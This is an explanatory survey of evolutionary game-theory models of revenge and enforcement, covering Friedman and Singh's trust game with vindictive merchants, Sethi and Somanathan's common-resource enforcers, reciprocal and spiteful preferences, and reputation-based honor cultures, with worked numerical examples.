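In Friedman and Singh's numerical example, all the agents are materialists, and merchants are either materialists (*v* = 0) or vindictive (*v* = 2). Merchants and agents do the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time (the tremble rate, *e*). For example, a clerk ships goods that the merchant meant to keep, or an agent who meant to pay falls ill. Agents also mistake a vindictive merchant for a materialist, or the reverse, 10% of the time (the misperception rate, *a*).

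What people do then depends on the share of merchants who are vindictive:

| Vindictive share | Merchants who try to trade | Agents try to be honest with | Payoff of a materialist merchant | Payoff of a vindictive merchant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.6% | none | nobody | −0.045 | −0.140 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | the vindictive | merchants who seem vindictive | −0.036 | 0.418 |
| 75% or more | all | everyone | 0.855 | 0.760 |

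The second row shows a *separating equilibrium*, in which the two types behave differently. Agents cheat a vindictive merchant 14% of the time, either because they misread her or by accident. She averages 0.86 × 1 − 0.14 × 3 = 0.44 per shipment, or 0.418 after counting the 5% of the time she fails to ship by mistake. A materialist trades only by mistake, and agents then usually cheat her.

The first two rows overlap because each pattern sustains itself. If only vindictive merchants try to trade, the arrival of the goods is evidence that the sender is vindictive, so agents take the signs seriously even when few merchants are vindictive. But Friedman and Singh (2006) point out in *Equilibrium Vengeance*, an earlier draft of the paper, that agents also need to perceive a merchant's type directly, because otherwise materialists could get the same treatment just by sending their goods.

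Since vindictive merchants earn more in the separating equilibrium, their share grows until it passes 13.6% and that equilibrium disappears. Between 13.6% and 75%, some materialists trade and some agents ignore what they see. Vindictive merchants still earn more, so their share keeps growing.

When 75% of merchants are vindictive, even one who looks like a materialist has a 25% chance of being vindictive. Above that share, agents are honest with everyone, so materialists get the same treatment as vindictive merchants without spending 2 on revenge whenever an agent defaults by accident. Materialists earn 0.855 and vindictive merchants earn 0.760, so the vindictive share falls again. Neither the separating equilibrium nor the one in which everybody trades can last.

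### An equilibrium with equal payoffs

Friedman and Singh worked out where such a population could settle by borrowing an idea from competitive markets, where the firms that survive in the long run all make the same profit. In their *evolutionary perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, everyone acts sensibly on what they know, all surviving types within a population earn the same material payoff, and no other type could enter and earn more. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi independently used essentially the same concept in a model of bargaining.

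In the long run, both the share of vindictive merchants and the strength of their vindictiveness can change. The misperception rate changes too, because a furious person is easier to recognise than a slightly resentful one. Friedman and Singh assume that

*a* = 0.5 × exp(−*kv*²),

where a higher *k* means sharper perception. At *v* = 0, agents are only guessing, and as *v* grows their errors become rare.

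Two forces then act on *v*. A more vindictive merchant is easier to recognise, so fewer agents cheat her, but she also spends more whenever one does. Equating these effects, and requiring vindictive and materialist merchants to earn the same, gives an equation for *v*:

*kv*³ + 2*kv*² + 2 = 2 exp(*kv*²).

For *k* = 0.1, the positive solution is about 4.5, which gives a misperception rate of about 7%. If *c* is 0.5, revenge reduces a cheat's payoff by 9.

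The vindictive share follows from the agents' side. It has to leave an agent indifferent between honesty and cheating when a merchant looks like a materialist, which gives

*x* = (1 − *a*) / (1 + (*v*/*c* − 2)*a*),

or about 64%. A merchant who looks like a materialist is then vindictive with a probability of about 11%. By cheating her, the agent gains 1 if she is a materialist or not, but faces an 11% chance of losing 9, and the two balance.

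Since the agent is indifferent, he can act on the merchant's appearance some of the time and be honest the rest. With *e* = 0.05, the two types of merchant earn equal payoffs if agents act on appearance about 17% of the time. A materialist then suffers a default on about 20% of her shipments, and a vindictive merchant on about 6%. But each default leaves the materialist 2 worse off than an honest deal would have, and the vindictive merchant 6.5 worse off, including the 4.5 she spends on revenge. The expected loss is about 0.39 for both. After allowing for shipments that stay at home by mistake, both average a payoff of about 0.58.

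A slightly weaker or stronger taste for revenge would not help a vindictive merchant. With *v* = 4, agents would mistake her for a materialist 10% of the time, and the extra cheating would outweigh what she saved on revenge. With *v* = 5, they would make this mistake only 4% of the time, but each act of revenge would cost her more.

So trade survives with a mixture of types, and the materialists benefit from the deterrence that the others provide. Friedman and Singh proved that for *c* below 1, a moderate *k* and a low enough tremble rate, there is exactly one equilibrium of this kind. In the only other long-run equilibrium, every merchant is a materialist and nobody tries to trade. They conjectured that a noisy ultimatum game would also have two equilibria, one with only materialist responders and greedy offers, and one with a mixture of responders and more generous offers.

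### Why sharper perception leads to more errors

One might expect sharper perception to help vindictive people stand out and so make misreadings rarer. In this model it makes misreadings more common. Solving the equations for three values of *k*, with *c* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.05, gives:

| Sharpness of perception, *k* | Strength of vengeance, *v* | Misperception rate | Vindictive share | How often agents heed appearances | Payoff of both types |
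|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 7% | 64% | 17% | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 14% | 66% | 10% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 19% | 71% | 8% | 0.75 |

If *k* rose from 0.1 to 0.5 while *v* stayed at 4.5, agents would almost never make a mistake. Vindictive merchants would then be far more vengeful than they needed to be for agents to recognize them, and milder ones would do better. As *v* falls, vindictive merchants become harder to tell from materialists, and in equilibrium this outweighs the direct gain from better perception, so agents make more mistakes. Merchants can tolerate these because each one does less harm. At *v* = 1.4, a default leaves a vindictive merchant 3.4 worse off than an honest deal, about half as much as at *v* = 4.5.

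The cost of revenge, *c*, affects the share of merchants who are vindictive but not *v*. If *c* fell from 0.5 to 0.25 with *k* at 0.1, the same spending would do twice the harm, and the vindictive share would fall from 64% to about 45% because fewer vindictive merchants would be enough to keep agents honest. More frequent accidents affect neither *v* nor the share. They hurt vindictive merchants more than materialists, so agents have to heed appearances more often to keep the two types' payoffs equal. With a tremble rate of 10%, they would do so about 39% of the time.

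### Where the equilibrium may fail

Friedman and Singh did not prove that a population would reach this equilibrium or stay there. It might keep circling instead, like the population in Güth, Kliemt and Peleg's trust game. In simulations that started close to the equilibrium, the population's average over time seemed to approach it, but the population could still keep swinging around that average.

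The equilibrium also requires the misperception rate to fall quickly enough as people become more vindictive. Friedman and Singh show that no such equilibrium exists if that rate is 1/(2 + *kv*), because it then falls too slowly for extra vindictiveness to bring enough recognition. With their original formula, the equilibrium disappears if *k* is above about 0.61 or if accidents are too common (above about 13% when *k* = 0.1).

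The formula also raises a problem when newcomers have a mild taste for revenge. In the equilibrium with *k* = 0.1, agents correctly recognise 93% of materialists, but the formula implies that they would take a merchant with *v* = 1 for a vindictive type 55% of the time. She would spend little on revenge and earn about 0.61 on average, more than the 0.58 that the established types earn. The calculation for *v* = 4.5 compares it only with nearby values, so it does not test *v* = 1. It seems more plausible that agents would perceive her much as they perceive a materialist, and then she would earn less than either type. The equilibrium depends on an assumption like this about how agents perceive intermediate types.

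### The threshold problem

None of this explains how vengeance could begin. In *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, Friedman and Singh (2004) ask how a taste for revenge could evolve from nothing if it changes in small steps, as traits like height usually do.

Suppose agents recognise every merchant's *v* perfectly, with *c* = 0.5 and trembles of 5%. A materialist averages −0.045, because she occasionally sends goods by mistake. A merchant with *v* = 0.4 averages −0.064, because agents still cheat her and she also spends something on revenge. Just above *v* = 0.5, the average jumps to about 0.83. Selection would push any *v* below 0.5 back down to 0, even though a merchant just above 0.5 would do much better.

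When agents make mistakes, even a large jump may fail. As with the unreliable scowl in the previous section, agents will ignore a vindictive appearance when very few merchants are vindictive, unless they can already tell from the trade itself that a merchant is vindictive.

Small groups offer a way across. Suppose the merchant and the agent live in the same town and swap roles from time to time, and each expects the other to repay honesty with honesty and cheating with cheating. The agent values each future deal at a fraction *δ* of the one before it, which reflects both the delay and the chance that it never happens. Honesty brings him 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …, or 1/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings him 2 − *v*/*c* once and nothing afterwards. He therefore does better by being honest if

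*δ* > (*c* − *v*) / (2*c* − *v*).

A neighbour stays honest with a materialist only if the neighbour's *δ* is above 1/2. With a merchant whose *v* is 0.25, half the level needed to deter a stranger, *δ* only has to be above 1/3. Her mild vengefulness therefore keeps neighbours honest when their *δ* is between 1/3 and 1/2. If there are enough of these neighbours, she gains more from their honesty than she loses by taking revenge, and *v* can start to rise.

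Revenge is also easier in a small group, because a merchant can tell the neighbours what happened and they can take their business elsewhere. This lowers both *c* and the threshold.

Easier revenge within the town may not raise *v* far enough, however. If gossip lowered *c* to 0.1 there, a *v* slightly above 0.1 would deter neighbours, and dealings among them would give nobody a reason to develop the *v* of 0.5 needed against strangers. Something else would have to raise *v* to 0.5, and Friedman and Singh's explanation of how groups deal with mimics suggests one possibility.

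### Viceroys and the norms of small groups

Friedman and Singh use the name "Viceroys" for merchants who look vindictive but aren't, after a butterfly that resembles the monarch. Birds learn to avoid monarchs, which taste terrible because they feed on toxic milkweed. The viceroy gets the same protection without the poisonous diet, although Friedman and Singh note that the field evidence doesn't settle whether viceroys have become unpalatable too. In the trust game, when every agent means to be honest with merchants who look vindictive, a perfect mimic earns 0.855, compared with 0.760 for a vindictive merchant with *v* = 2.

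Mimicry is hard to keep up within a small group, where members deal with one another repeatedly, talk, and soon find out who really takes revenge. It is easier with outsiders, who rarely meet the same member twice. They may recognise a merchant's group and know its reputation, but they know little about her. Each member would like the group to have a fearsome reputation while the others bear the losses from taking the revenge that maintains it.

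Friedman and Singh propose that groups prevent this through norms about how much revenge is proper. Someone who falls short of the norm loses status, and with it her place in the queue for things like home sites, fishing holes and marriage partners. This requires little extra from the group, since it has to allocate those things anyway. Some punishments bring the group a profit. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom told Friedman about "cow jails" in Nepal, where a village impounds cows caught grazing in the wrong place and keeps the milk until the owner pays a fine.

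In the formal version, the norm asks for revenge of strength *vₙ*, and a member who takes revenge of strength *v* instead loses status worth (*v* − *vₙ*)²/(2*t*), where *t* measures the group's tolerance. Because outsiders respond to the group's reputation, she can treat the risk of being cheated as given. After an outsider cheats her, cutting her revenge by one small unit saves her one unit of payoff, while the loss of status grows by (*vₙ* − *v*)/*t*. She settles where these are equal:

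*v* = *vₙ* − *t*.

Members of a group with a norm of 3 and a tolerance of 1 will therefore take revenge of strength 2, so a group that wants a certain level of revenge has to set its norm above that level. Such a norm could also raise *v* above the threshold for strangers, provided that groups with stronger norms do better than their neighbours and other groups copy them.

Friedman and Singh also argue that selection among groups would move the norm to the level of revenge that is best for the group. But their condition for this level appears to be wrong. In their example, the misperception rate is 0.5 × exp(−*v*/*b*), and they put the best level at *v* = *b* − 2. With *b* = 4 and no trembles, that gives *v* = 2, where by their own payoffs members would average −0.21, compared with 0.32 at *v* = 8. The condition gives the level at which the group does worst. Norms may still sustain revenge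 that benefits a group, but this calculation doesn't show that groups will reach the best level.

Friedman and Singh compare repeated dealings to scaffolding, because they help vengeance cross the threshold and are no longer essential once *v* exceeds *c*. They compare norms to a trellis, which must stay in place, because without norms members would gradually cut back on revenge and the group's reputation would decay. They also acknowledge that a group that can easily punish its members can sustain a very wide range of behaviour, so their model explains how a norm of revenge could last but not why a group would have that norm rather than another.

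*How Moral Codes Evolve in a Trust Game* (Rabanal and Friedman, 2015) tests whether a shared code could work when agents can't see merchants' dispositions at all. Without a code, accidental cheating gradually reduces the share of vindictive merchants until trust collapses. Merchants who follow the code warn one another about cheats and split the cost of punishing them equally. When gossip is wrong 5% of the time, *v* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the model has an equilibrium in which about 51% of merchants follow the code and 94% of agents are honest.

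Whether the population stays near that point depends on how people adjust. If they imitate whoever is earning more, the shares slowly spiral away from it. If they usually choose the better option but sometimes err, the population settles close to it, with about 89% of agents honest. The population can still settle when gossip is wrong 24% of the time, but honesty then falls to about 54% and the population has to start closer to the equilibrium. These results assume that the group can stop merchants from listening to the gossip without contributing their share to the punishment. Rabanal and Friedman expect that a code would soon disappear if the group couldn't do this.

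## Enforcers and reciprocators sharing a common resource

Groups also have norms about how much each member may take from a shared resource. Each person who fishes a lake or cuts wood in a village forest leaves less for everyone else, so people who consider only their own gain take too much. In *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, Sethi and Somanathan (1996) asked whether people who give up some of their own gain to punish overuse can survive in such groups.

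### The temptation to overfish

In their model, *n* people decide how much labour to put in. The average catch per unit of labour, *A*(*X*), falls as the group's total labour *X* rises, and a unit of labour could earn *w* elsewhere. Someone who puts in *x* therefore earns

*x* · (*A*(*X*) − *w*).

Suppose 100 villagers share a lake, and a day's fishing brings in 22 − *X*/100 more than a day's wage, where *X* is the total number of days the village fishes. If everyone fishes 11 days, each day brings in 11 more than the wage and each person gains 121, the most they can gain by fishing equally. If everyone fishes 20 days, each day brings in 2 more than the wage and each person gains 40. But a single villager who fishes 20 days while the others fish 11 gains about 218, because the others bear nearly all of the loss from the smaller daily catch.

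Sethi and Somanathan allow only two levels of effort, a low one *xₗ* and a high one *xₕ*, and three ways of behaving. Cooperators choose the low effort and defectors the high one. Enforcers choose the low effort and then punish every defector, which lowers the defector's payoff by *δ* and the enforcer's own by *γ*. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the shares of cooperators, defectors and enforcers, they earn:

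- Cooperator: *xₗ*(*A*(*X*) − *w*)
- Defector: *xₕ*(*A*(*X*) − *w*) − *δns*₃
- Enforcer: *xₗ*(*A*(*X*) − *w*) − *γns*₂

The shares change according to Taylor and Jonker's equations. Sethi and Somanathan interpret this as imitation, in which villagers gradually copy whoever does well. Selection acts on behaviour, as in the contests between hawks and doves. An enforcer does what a vindictive person would do, but the model doesn't specify what anyone wants.

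### How many enforcers a village needs

Let each enforcer in the fishing village take 2.5 from each defector at a cost of 0.5. These are the payoffs for three different mixes:

| Cooperators | Enforcers | Defectors | A cooperator earns | An enforcer earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 24.0 | −25.0 | 41.1 |
| 69 | 30 | 1 | 120.0 | 119.5 | 143.2 |
| 49 | 50 | 1 | 120.0 | 119.5 | 93.2 |

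A village of defectors is stable whatever numbers one puts into the model, because a few enforcers can never do enough harm to cancel the gain from fishing longer. The lone enforcer in the first row, for example, has 98 people to punish, which reduces his own payoff by 49 but barely reduces each of theirs.

In the other two rows, the outcome depends on the number of enforcers. A defector's nine extra days bring him 9 × 11 = 99 if almost everyone else holds back, so restraint can last only if punishment takes more than that from him. In general, the share of enforcers must satisfy

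*s*₃ > (*xₕ* − *xₗ*)(*A*(*nxₗ*) − *w*) / (*δn*).

Here the right side is 99/250, or 39.6%, so the village needs 40 enforcers. The other 60 can be cooperators who never punish. If *δ* were below 0.99, even a village of only enforcers could not keep defectors out.

The enforcer's own cost, *γ*, does not appear in this condition because when defectors are very rare, enforcers have almost nobody to punish and earn practically the same as cooperators. But *γ* does affect how large an invasion the village can survive. Enforcers earn less than cooperators while defectors remain, so the defectors have to disappear before the enforcers become too few.

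Enforcers in this village only have to see who is fishing too long, and nobody needs to recognise anyone's type in advance. Sethi and Somanathan note that enforcers can miss some offenders as long as they catch enough of them. Defectors don't look ahead. They fish their 20 days, are punished, and lose followers because they do badly, much as hawks die out among retaliators without being deterred.

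Real villagers would presumably expect the punishment. In *Understanding reciprocity*, a survey of this literature, Sethi and Somanathan say that one way reciprocity can last in occasional dealings is that a readiness to punish selfish acts can lead opportunists to cooperate. An opportunist in the fishing village would only have to know that about 40 of his neighbours were enforcers, not which ones.

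### How the norm wears away

Once the defectors have gone, enforcers and cooperators both earn 121, so their shares drift neutrally, as those of doves and retaliators do. If the number of enforcers drifts from 50 down to 39, a lone defector will earn 120.7 and a cooperator 120.0, so overfishing will spread.

Repeated small invasions make matters worse because each one reduces the enforcers' share of the population. Suppose 45% of a village are enforcers, and 1% of the villagers, drawn from both groups, start defecting. According to the equations, enforcers fall to about 44% by the time the defectors have disappeared. A second wave of the same size leaves them below 43%. During a third, they fall below the threshold before the defectors are gone, and the norm collapses.

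Sethi and Somanathan recognised this problem. If a few people keep turning into defectors and nobody turns into anything else, restraint is not stable. They therefore worked out an example in which a small part of the population is constantly replaced by newcomers, a third of each type. With replacement rates between 0.5% and 5%, one stable outcome has about 56% cooperators, 43–44% enforcers and less than 1% defectors. (In the other, nearly everyone defects.)

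This rescue works only if some newcomers are enforcers, because cooperators still earn slightly more than enforcers, whose numbers would otherwise fall. That might describe a village where some children always grow up indignant about cheats. But the supply of such children is an assumption of the model, so the model doesn't fully explain why punishment survives.

### Prices, nets and outsiders

Anything that makes fishing more profitable raises the number of enforcers the village needs. Suppose a day's catch is worth 32 − *X*/100 and the daily wage is 10, which gives the same net return as before. If the price of fish rises by half and people fish as much as before, a day will bring in 1.5 × 21 − 10 = 21.5 after deducting the wage. Nine extra days are then worth 193.5, and restraint requires 77.4% enforcers instead of 39.6%. Better nets would also raise the required share, while higher wages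 would lower it.

Weaker sanctions also raise the threshold. If punishment took only 1.25 from a defector, the village would need 79.2% enforcers. Sethi and Somanathan expect sanctions to weaken as a community becomes less isolated, because exclusion from village festivals matters less to someone with friends in town. A growing population probably has the same effect by making people more anonymous.

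The change in behaviour can be abrupt. With 50 enforcers, the village goes on as before until the price of fish has risen by about 14%. A slightly larger rise lets defectors spread until everyone defects. If the price later falls back, the village doesn't recover, because a population of defectors is stable at the old price too.

Sethi and Somanathan also let the stock of fish or trees grow back at its own rate. When the norm fails, the stock declines to a lower level or disappears. Extinction is possible if harvesting is still profitable when the stock is already too small to replace itself.

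Their historical example is from the forests of Kumaun and Garhwal in northern India. Before the British conquest in 1815, nearly all the forest belonged to one village or another, and norms, sometimes backed by village councils, governed its use. Between 1911 and 1917, the colonial government took over vast areas to supply timber for railways. Villagers responded with mass protests and huge fires. In 1925, the government, alarmed, opened the less valuable oak forests to all genuine residents of Kumaun, whichever village they came from. People began cutting in forests they had regarded as their neighbours', and in 1931 the conservator of forests wrote that the oak was "melting away in Kumaun like an iceberg on the equator".

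The order weakened local sanctions by admitting outsiders and by giving legal backing to those who broke with custom. The model predicts the rapid deforestation that followed. But we would also expect it if the villagers had been self-interested all along and had held back only because they had to live with the same neighbours for years to come.

Sethi and Somanathan object to this alternative because the theory of repeated games permits too many outcomes. Under the theory, villages could cooperate forever, never, or every other decade, whereas in the case studies cooperation usually lasts and is very hard to restore once lost. The objection is fair against the theory in its general form, but a village of self-interested people could also be slow to recover if nobody expected the others to limit their use of the resource.

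### Reciprocators who can see whom they are dealing with

Five years later, the same two economists turned to preferences. Sethi and Somanathan, in *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity*, studied people whose goodwill depends on the other person's character. Noeske gives the formula. Person *i* maximises her own material payoff plus the other person's payoff multiplied by the weight

[*αᵢ* + *λ*(*αⱼ* − *αᵢ*)] / (1 + *λ*).

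Here *αᵢ* is her own basic altruism, which is at least 0 and less than 1, and *αⱼ* is the other person's. The number *λ* measures how strongly she responds to the difference between the two values. A materialist has *α* = 0 and *λ* = 0, so she gives no weight to anyone else. A reciprocator gives a materialist a weight of *α*(1 − *λ*)/(1 + *λ*), which is negative if *λ* is above 1. She gives another reciprocator like herself a weight of *α*/(1 + *λ*), which is positive.

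Take a reciprocator with *α* = 0.3 and *λ* = 2. She puts a weight of −0.1 on a materialist's payoff and +0.1 on that of her own kind. On Alger's lake, if each person knows the other's type, the material payoffs are:

| Pair | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two materialists | 16.00 each | 32.00 |
| Reciprocator and materialist | 16.04 and 15.79 | 31.83 |
| Two reciprocators | 16.15 each | 32.30 |

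Reciprocators do better than materialists whichever type they meet, so they can invade and take over. While they are rare, they nearly always meet materialists and gain only through mild spite, which lowers the pair's combined earnings. Once reciprocators are common, they mostly meet one another and fish with more restraint. In this example, the population earns less than one made up only of materialists until about 53% of its members are reciprocators, and more after that.

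Sethi and Somanathan found this pattern in a class of *aggregative games*, in which a person's payoff depends on their own action and on the total of everyone's actions. They suggest that reciprocity could therefore persist even when whole groups compete or when people tend to meet others of their own type. Both conditions favour types that make their groups richer, which gives reciprocity an advantage over fixed spite.

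Cooperators could drift in among enforcers, but a plain altruist does badly among these reciprocators. If she puts a weight of 0.1 on everyone's payoff, as reciprocators do on each other's, her *α* is only 0.1, so a reciprocator puts a weight of about −0.03 on her payoff. She earns 15.87, less than the 16.15 that reciprocators earn with each other.

More altruistic reciprocators are a greater threat. A newcomer with *α* = 0.6 and the same *λ* puts no weight on the residents' payoffs, because they are less altruistic than she is, but they put a weight of 0.3 on hers. She earns 16.66 from them, so her type spreads. Under this formula, people gain from having a higher *α* than their neighbours, even when they treat those neighbours worse. Real reciprocators seem unlikely to go on admiring such a person for long.

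A reciprocator's hostility in this model also differs from an enforcer's. A defector who starts fishing 11 days escapes punishment, but a materialist on the lake can't placate a reciprocator by fishing less, because she dislikes his type, whatever he does. The model therefore depends on people recognising each other's types. Harris (2018), in *Preferences and Cooperation*, says that results of this kind usually assume people can observe types for free, and asks what happens when they have to pay for the information. Paying may not be worthwhile once nearly everybody is a reciprocator, as with detecting cheats in the trust game of Güth, Kliemt and Peleg.

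### Hostility towards everyone

Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *Interdependent Preference Formation*, studied people who want a higher payoff both in absolute terms and relative to the average. Such people put a negative weight on other people's payoffs, whatever those people's types, so they are spiteful in the sense used here. Koçkesen and colleagues proved that when materialists and spiteful people of this kind share a common resource, the materialists always earn less. If families with higher material payoffs have more surviving children, and the total population can't grow without limit, the materialists eventually disappear.

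In their two-person example, each player earns *x*(1 − *X*), where *x* is the player's own effort and *X* is their total effort. Two materialists each put in 0.33 and earn 0.111. If one of them is instead spiteful, and maximises her squared payoff divided by the average payoff, she puts in 0.41 and the materialist cuts his effort to 0.29. She then earns 0.121 and he earns 0.086. Two spiteful players each put in 0.375 and earn only 0.094. Spite wins because it earns more than materialism against either type of opponent, but when both players are spiteful, each earns less than if both were materialists.

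Negative weights can spread without positive ones, so a reciprocator's ill will towards materialists could have evolved without her goodwill towards other reciprocators. The goodwill does change the final result, because a population of reciprocators earns more than a population of materialists.

The three economists studied this advantage more generally in *On the Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (1997). They found it in models of public goods, arms races and competition between firms, but also found simple games in which materialists do strictly better. *Evolution of Interdependent Preferences in Aggregative Games* continues their work on games like the commons.

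*Elimination of non-individualistic preferences in large population aggregative games* (2019) limits this result by showing that when a whole large society plays such a game together, the individualistic type has the highest fitness whatever the mix of types. Presumably, one person's effort is then too small to make anyone retreat, so caring about other people's payoffs only distorts one's own choice. Koçkesen and colleagues also assumed that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and called this assumption "much more problematic" than the others.

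### Sanctions in villages and laboratories

Sethi and Somanathan collected field studies in which many people behave like enforcers. In fishing communities in Bahia, Brazil, those who break the local code may face anything from isolation to sabotage of their equipment. Lobster fishermen in Maine claim territories and warn intruders. If an intrusion continues, somebody destroys the intruder's gear, usually alone and in secret because doing so is illegal. The yearly lobster catch in Maine had shown no trend in a quarter of a century.

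The secrecy makes a personal reputation for toughness a less likely motive. But a fisherman who drives an intruder off his own grounds also gets more lobsters, so he may not be acting against his material interest. In the model, by contrast, enforcers share the benefit equally with everyone else.

Several of these studies also support the model's assumption that nobody punishes people for failing to punish. Some suggest that such second-order sanctions are unlikely, and one explicitly rules them out.

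Other communities hire someone to keep watch. In Kumaun, villagers paid forest watchmen from a voluntary fund, and the watchmen were more vigilant when the pay was better. With watchmen in place, the problem shifts from people overusing the forest to people refusing to pay. Sethi and Somanathan argue that the same model then applies, with enforcers punishing those who don't contribute.

Laboratory experiments give better control over motives. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported on a commons game with a known last round. According to Sethi and Somanathan, participants often paid to sanction others who took too much, although materialists would not do so in a game with a fixed end. But high cooperation was also possible when people could talk beforehand and could not punish anyone. The experiments are therefore good evidence that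 people are willing to punish, but weaker evidence that restraint depends on punishment.

They also leave open why people punish. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, compared an evolutionary model with laboratory games in which people contribute to a common fund and can punish one another. They concluded that participants punish defectors because they dislike having less than others. People with this motive would usually punish the same targets as people seeking revenge, because a defector nearly always has more than the cooperators. Their model, like the 1996 one, ends in either general defection or coordination, depending on which preferences predominate.

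A simulation published by the SES Library at Arizona State University lets readers run the 1996 model. It starts with four cooperators, two defectors and two enforcers sharing the resource. At a penalty of 0.5, defectors take over and the resource declines sharply. As the penalty rises towards 7, it reaches a level at which cooperators and enforcers replace the defectors.

In all these versions, everyone interacts with the whole group. Noailly, Withagen and van den Bergh (2005), in *Spatial Evolution of Social Norms in a Common-Pool Resource Game*, placed the users around a circle, where each sees only two neighbours and copies whichever nearby strategy earns the most on average. Cooperators, defectors and enforcers can then coexist, which is impossible in the original village because cooperators always earn more than enforcers while any defectors remain. On a circle, a cooperator next to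 a successful defector may start defecting, but users farther away see neither of them. Noailly and colleagues also found that cooperation is more likely when the model includes the growth and depletion of the resource.

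## Honor cultures where no outside authority punishes

In an *honor culture*, people answer theft and insult with open violence and want word of it to spread, unlike the Maine lobstermen, who wreck an intruder's gear in secret. Anthropologists, sociologists and historians described such communities around the Mediterranean and in the American South. According to a review by Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024), men there had to build a reputation for quick, aggressive retaliation to deter theft.

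The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in 1996 that honor cultures arise where property is easy to steal and the law is weak. Herders are their main example, because a thief can drive off a family's flock in a night but can't carry away a wheat field. If the nearest sheriff is days away, the herder has to protect the animals himself. Nisbett and Cohen traced the honor culture of the American South to Scots-Irish settlers, who brought a herding economy and a habit of answering insults with force.

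### What a reputation for revenge is worth

Suppose a neighbour steals a sheep worth 4, and revenge would cost the herder 2 in trouble and risk. It won't bring back the sheep. But each of his other neighbours has a 20% chance of robbing him later if they think he is harmless, and will leave him alone if they hear that he took revenge. Every neighbour who hears therefore saves him 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, and revenge pays once three of them have heard. In general, it pays when

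*n* · *r* · *L* > *C*,

where *n* is the number of people who hear of it, *r* is the chance that each would otherwise rob him, *L* is the loss from a theft and *C* is the cost of revenge. Herding raises both *r* and *L*. But *C* can be much higher than 2. If the thief has brothers who are likely to shoot back, and *C* is 20, at least 26 neighbours would have to hear.

The size of the community matters because news of revenge has to reach the people who might steal. With ten neighbours, the herder expects two thefts if he does nothing, and revenge can prevent both. In a city he might expect the same two thefts from 10,000 strangers, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of robbing him. If thirty of them hear of his revenge, it saves him only 30 × 0.0002 × 4 = 0.024. Small groups helped vindictive responders in the ultimatum game for a different reason, as rejecting offers hurt the responders less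 than it hurt their competitors.

False rumours also reduce the benefit of revenge. If each neighbour has a 10% chance of hearing the opposite of what happened, 90% stay away if he takes revenge, but 10% would stay away even if he did nothing. Revenge therefore deters only an extra 80%, so its benefit per neighbour is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and four neighbours have to hear instead of three for it to be worthwhile. If rumours are wrong 40% of the time, thirteen have to hear.

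In this calculation the neighbours respond to the herder's public record, not to his expression or what he wants, so fake scowls are largely no longer a problem. But a materialist would also take revenge if he expected the news to spread. *Street Crime and Street Culture* (Silverman, 2002) models communities in which people who gain nothing directly from street crime still invest in violence because it earns them deference.

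When the inequality fails, as when nobody will hear about the revenge or the herder is about to leave the valley, a materialist lets a theft go, while a vindictive herder takes revenge anyway and ends up materially worse off. The vindictive herder's preference gives him an advantage over the materialist only if others can tell that he would take revenge even then, or if materialists tend to underestimate how far news of revenge will spread.

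Fighting over an insult is harder to explain, because an insult takes nothing from its target. One answer is that an insult is an easy way to test whether someone will fight back. Thrasher and Handfield (2018), in *Honor and Violence*, cite the sociologist Diego Gambetta's work on prisons, where inmates use minor violations or assaults to sort newcomers into fighters and passive victims. A man who lets a small affront pass gives onlookers some reason to think he would let a theft pass too.

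### Contests in which fighters acquire a name

In the original hawk–dove game, animals remembered nothing, so hitting back brought no benefit in later contests. *Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (McElreath 2003) adds a strategy in which individuals base their behavior on their opponent's reputation. This strategy does well when the prize is large relative to the harm from losing a fight, when communities are stable, and when people know one another's reputations well but sometimes get them wrong. The population can end up fighting less often even though its members are more willing to fight.

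The first two conditions match the herder's calculation, since a valuable prize raises *L* relative to *C*, and a stable community gives him more future dealings with people who know his record. It is more surprising that some error helps. It may do so because mistaken challenges keep testing people's will to fight. If nobody ever challenged a man with a fearsome reputation, he could lose that will without anyone finding out, much as doves can drift into a population of retaliators.

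*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* focuses on how people learn about each other's records of fighting or yielding. A challenger decides whether to take something from a defender, who then fights or yields. If nobody knows the defenders' records, deterrence can't evolve. As long as some challengers take things, yielders do better than fighters, and once few fighters are left, every challenger takes.

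The model then lets challengers give up *a* of their payoff to find out whether a defender is tough or weak. Some challengers always take the defender's property, some always respect it, and some check first and take only from the weak. Fighters now have an advantage, because the challengers who check leave them alone. But once fighters are common, challengers who respect everybody replace the checkers, for the same reason that thieves stopped looking at farmers' faces. A tough record then no longer brings any benefit.

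Even a small *a* can therefore unsettle deterrence, but *a* should be small in a medium-sized community, because people can often learn their neighbours' records just by taking part in gossip. If they enjoy gossip for its own sake, they may keep learning these records even when the information hardly ever affects what they do.

### Adding the police

Andrzej Nowak, Michele Gelfand and colleagues simulated honor cultures with an outside authority in 2016. As APS's *New Research From Psychological Science* explains, their model contains four kinds of agent:

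- Aggressive agents attack others who seem weaker.
- Honor agents always fight back when someone confronts them.
- Rational agents fight back if they are stronger and surrender if they are weaker.
- Interest agents call the police.

The researchers varied how tough the environment was and how effective the authorities were. Honor agents did better when the authorities were ineffective, no matter how tough the environment was. When the authorities were reliable, both honor agents and aggressive agents died out.

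When authorities were weak, the numbers of honor agents and aggressive agents depended on each other, like those of predators and prey. Aggressors presumably do well among agents who surrender, which gives an advantage to agents who fight back. Once honor agents have made aggression unprofitable, always fighting back has little use, so agents who surrender can return and aggressors have victims again.

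The herder's calculation suggests why authorities matter so much. Suppose a court has a probability *p* of restoring any stolen sheep, and the same probability of punishing a private avenger, who then loses 10. If all ten neighbours would hear of the herder's revenge, it saves him an expected 8(1 − *p*) and loses him an expected 2 + 10*p*. Revenge is worthwhile only if *p* is below one third. Even a fairly unreliable court can therefore deter revenge, because it both reduces the benefit and adds a risk of punishment.

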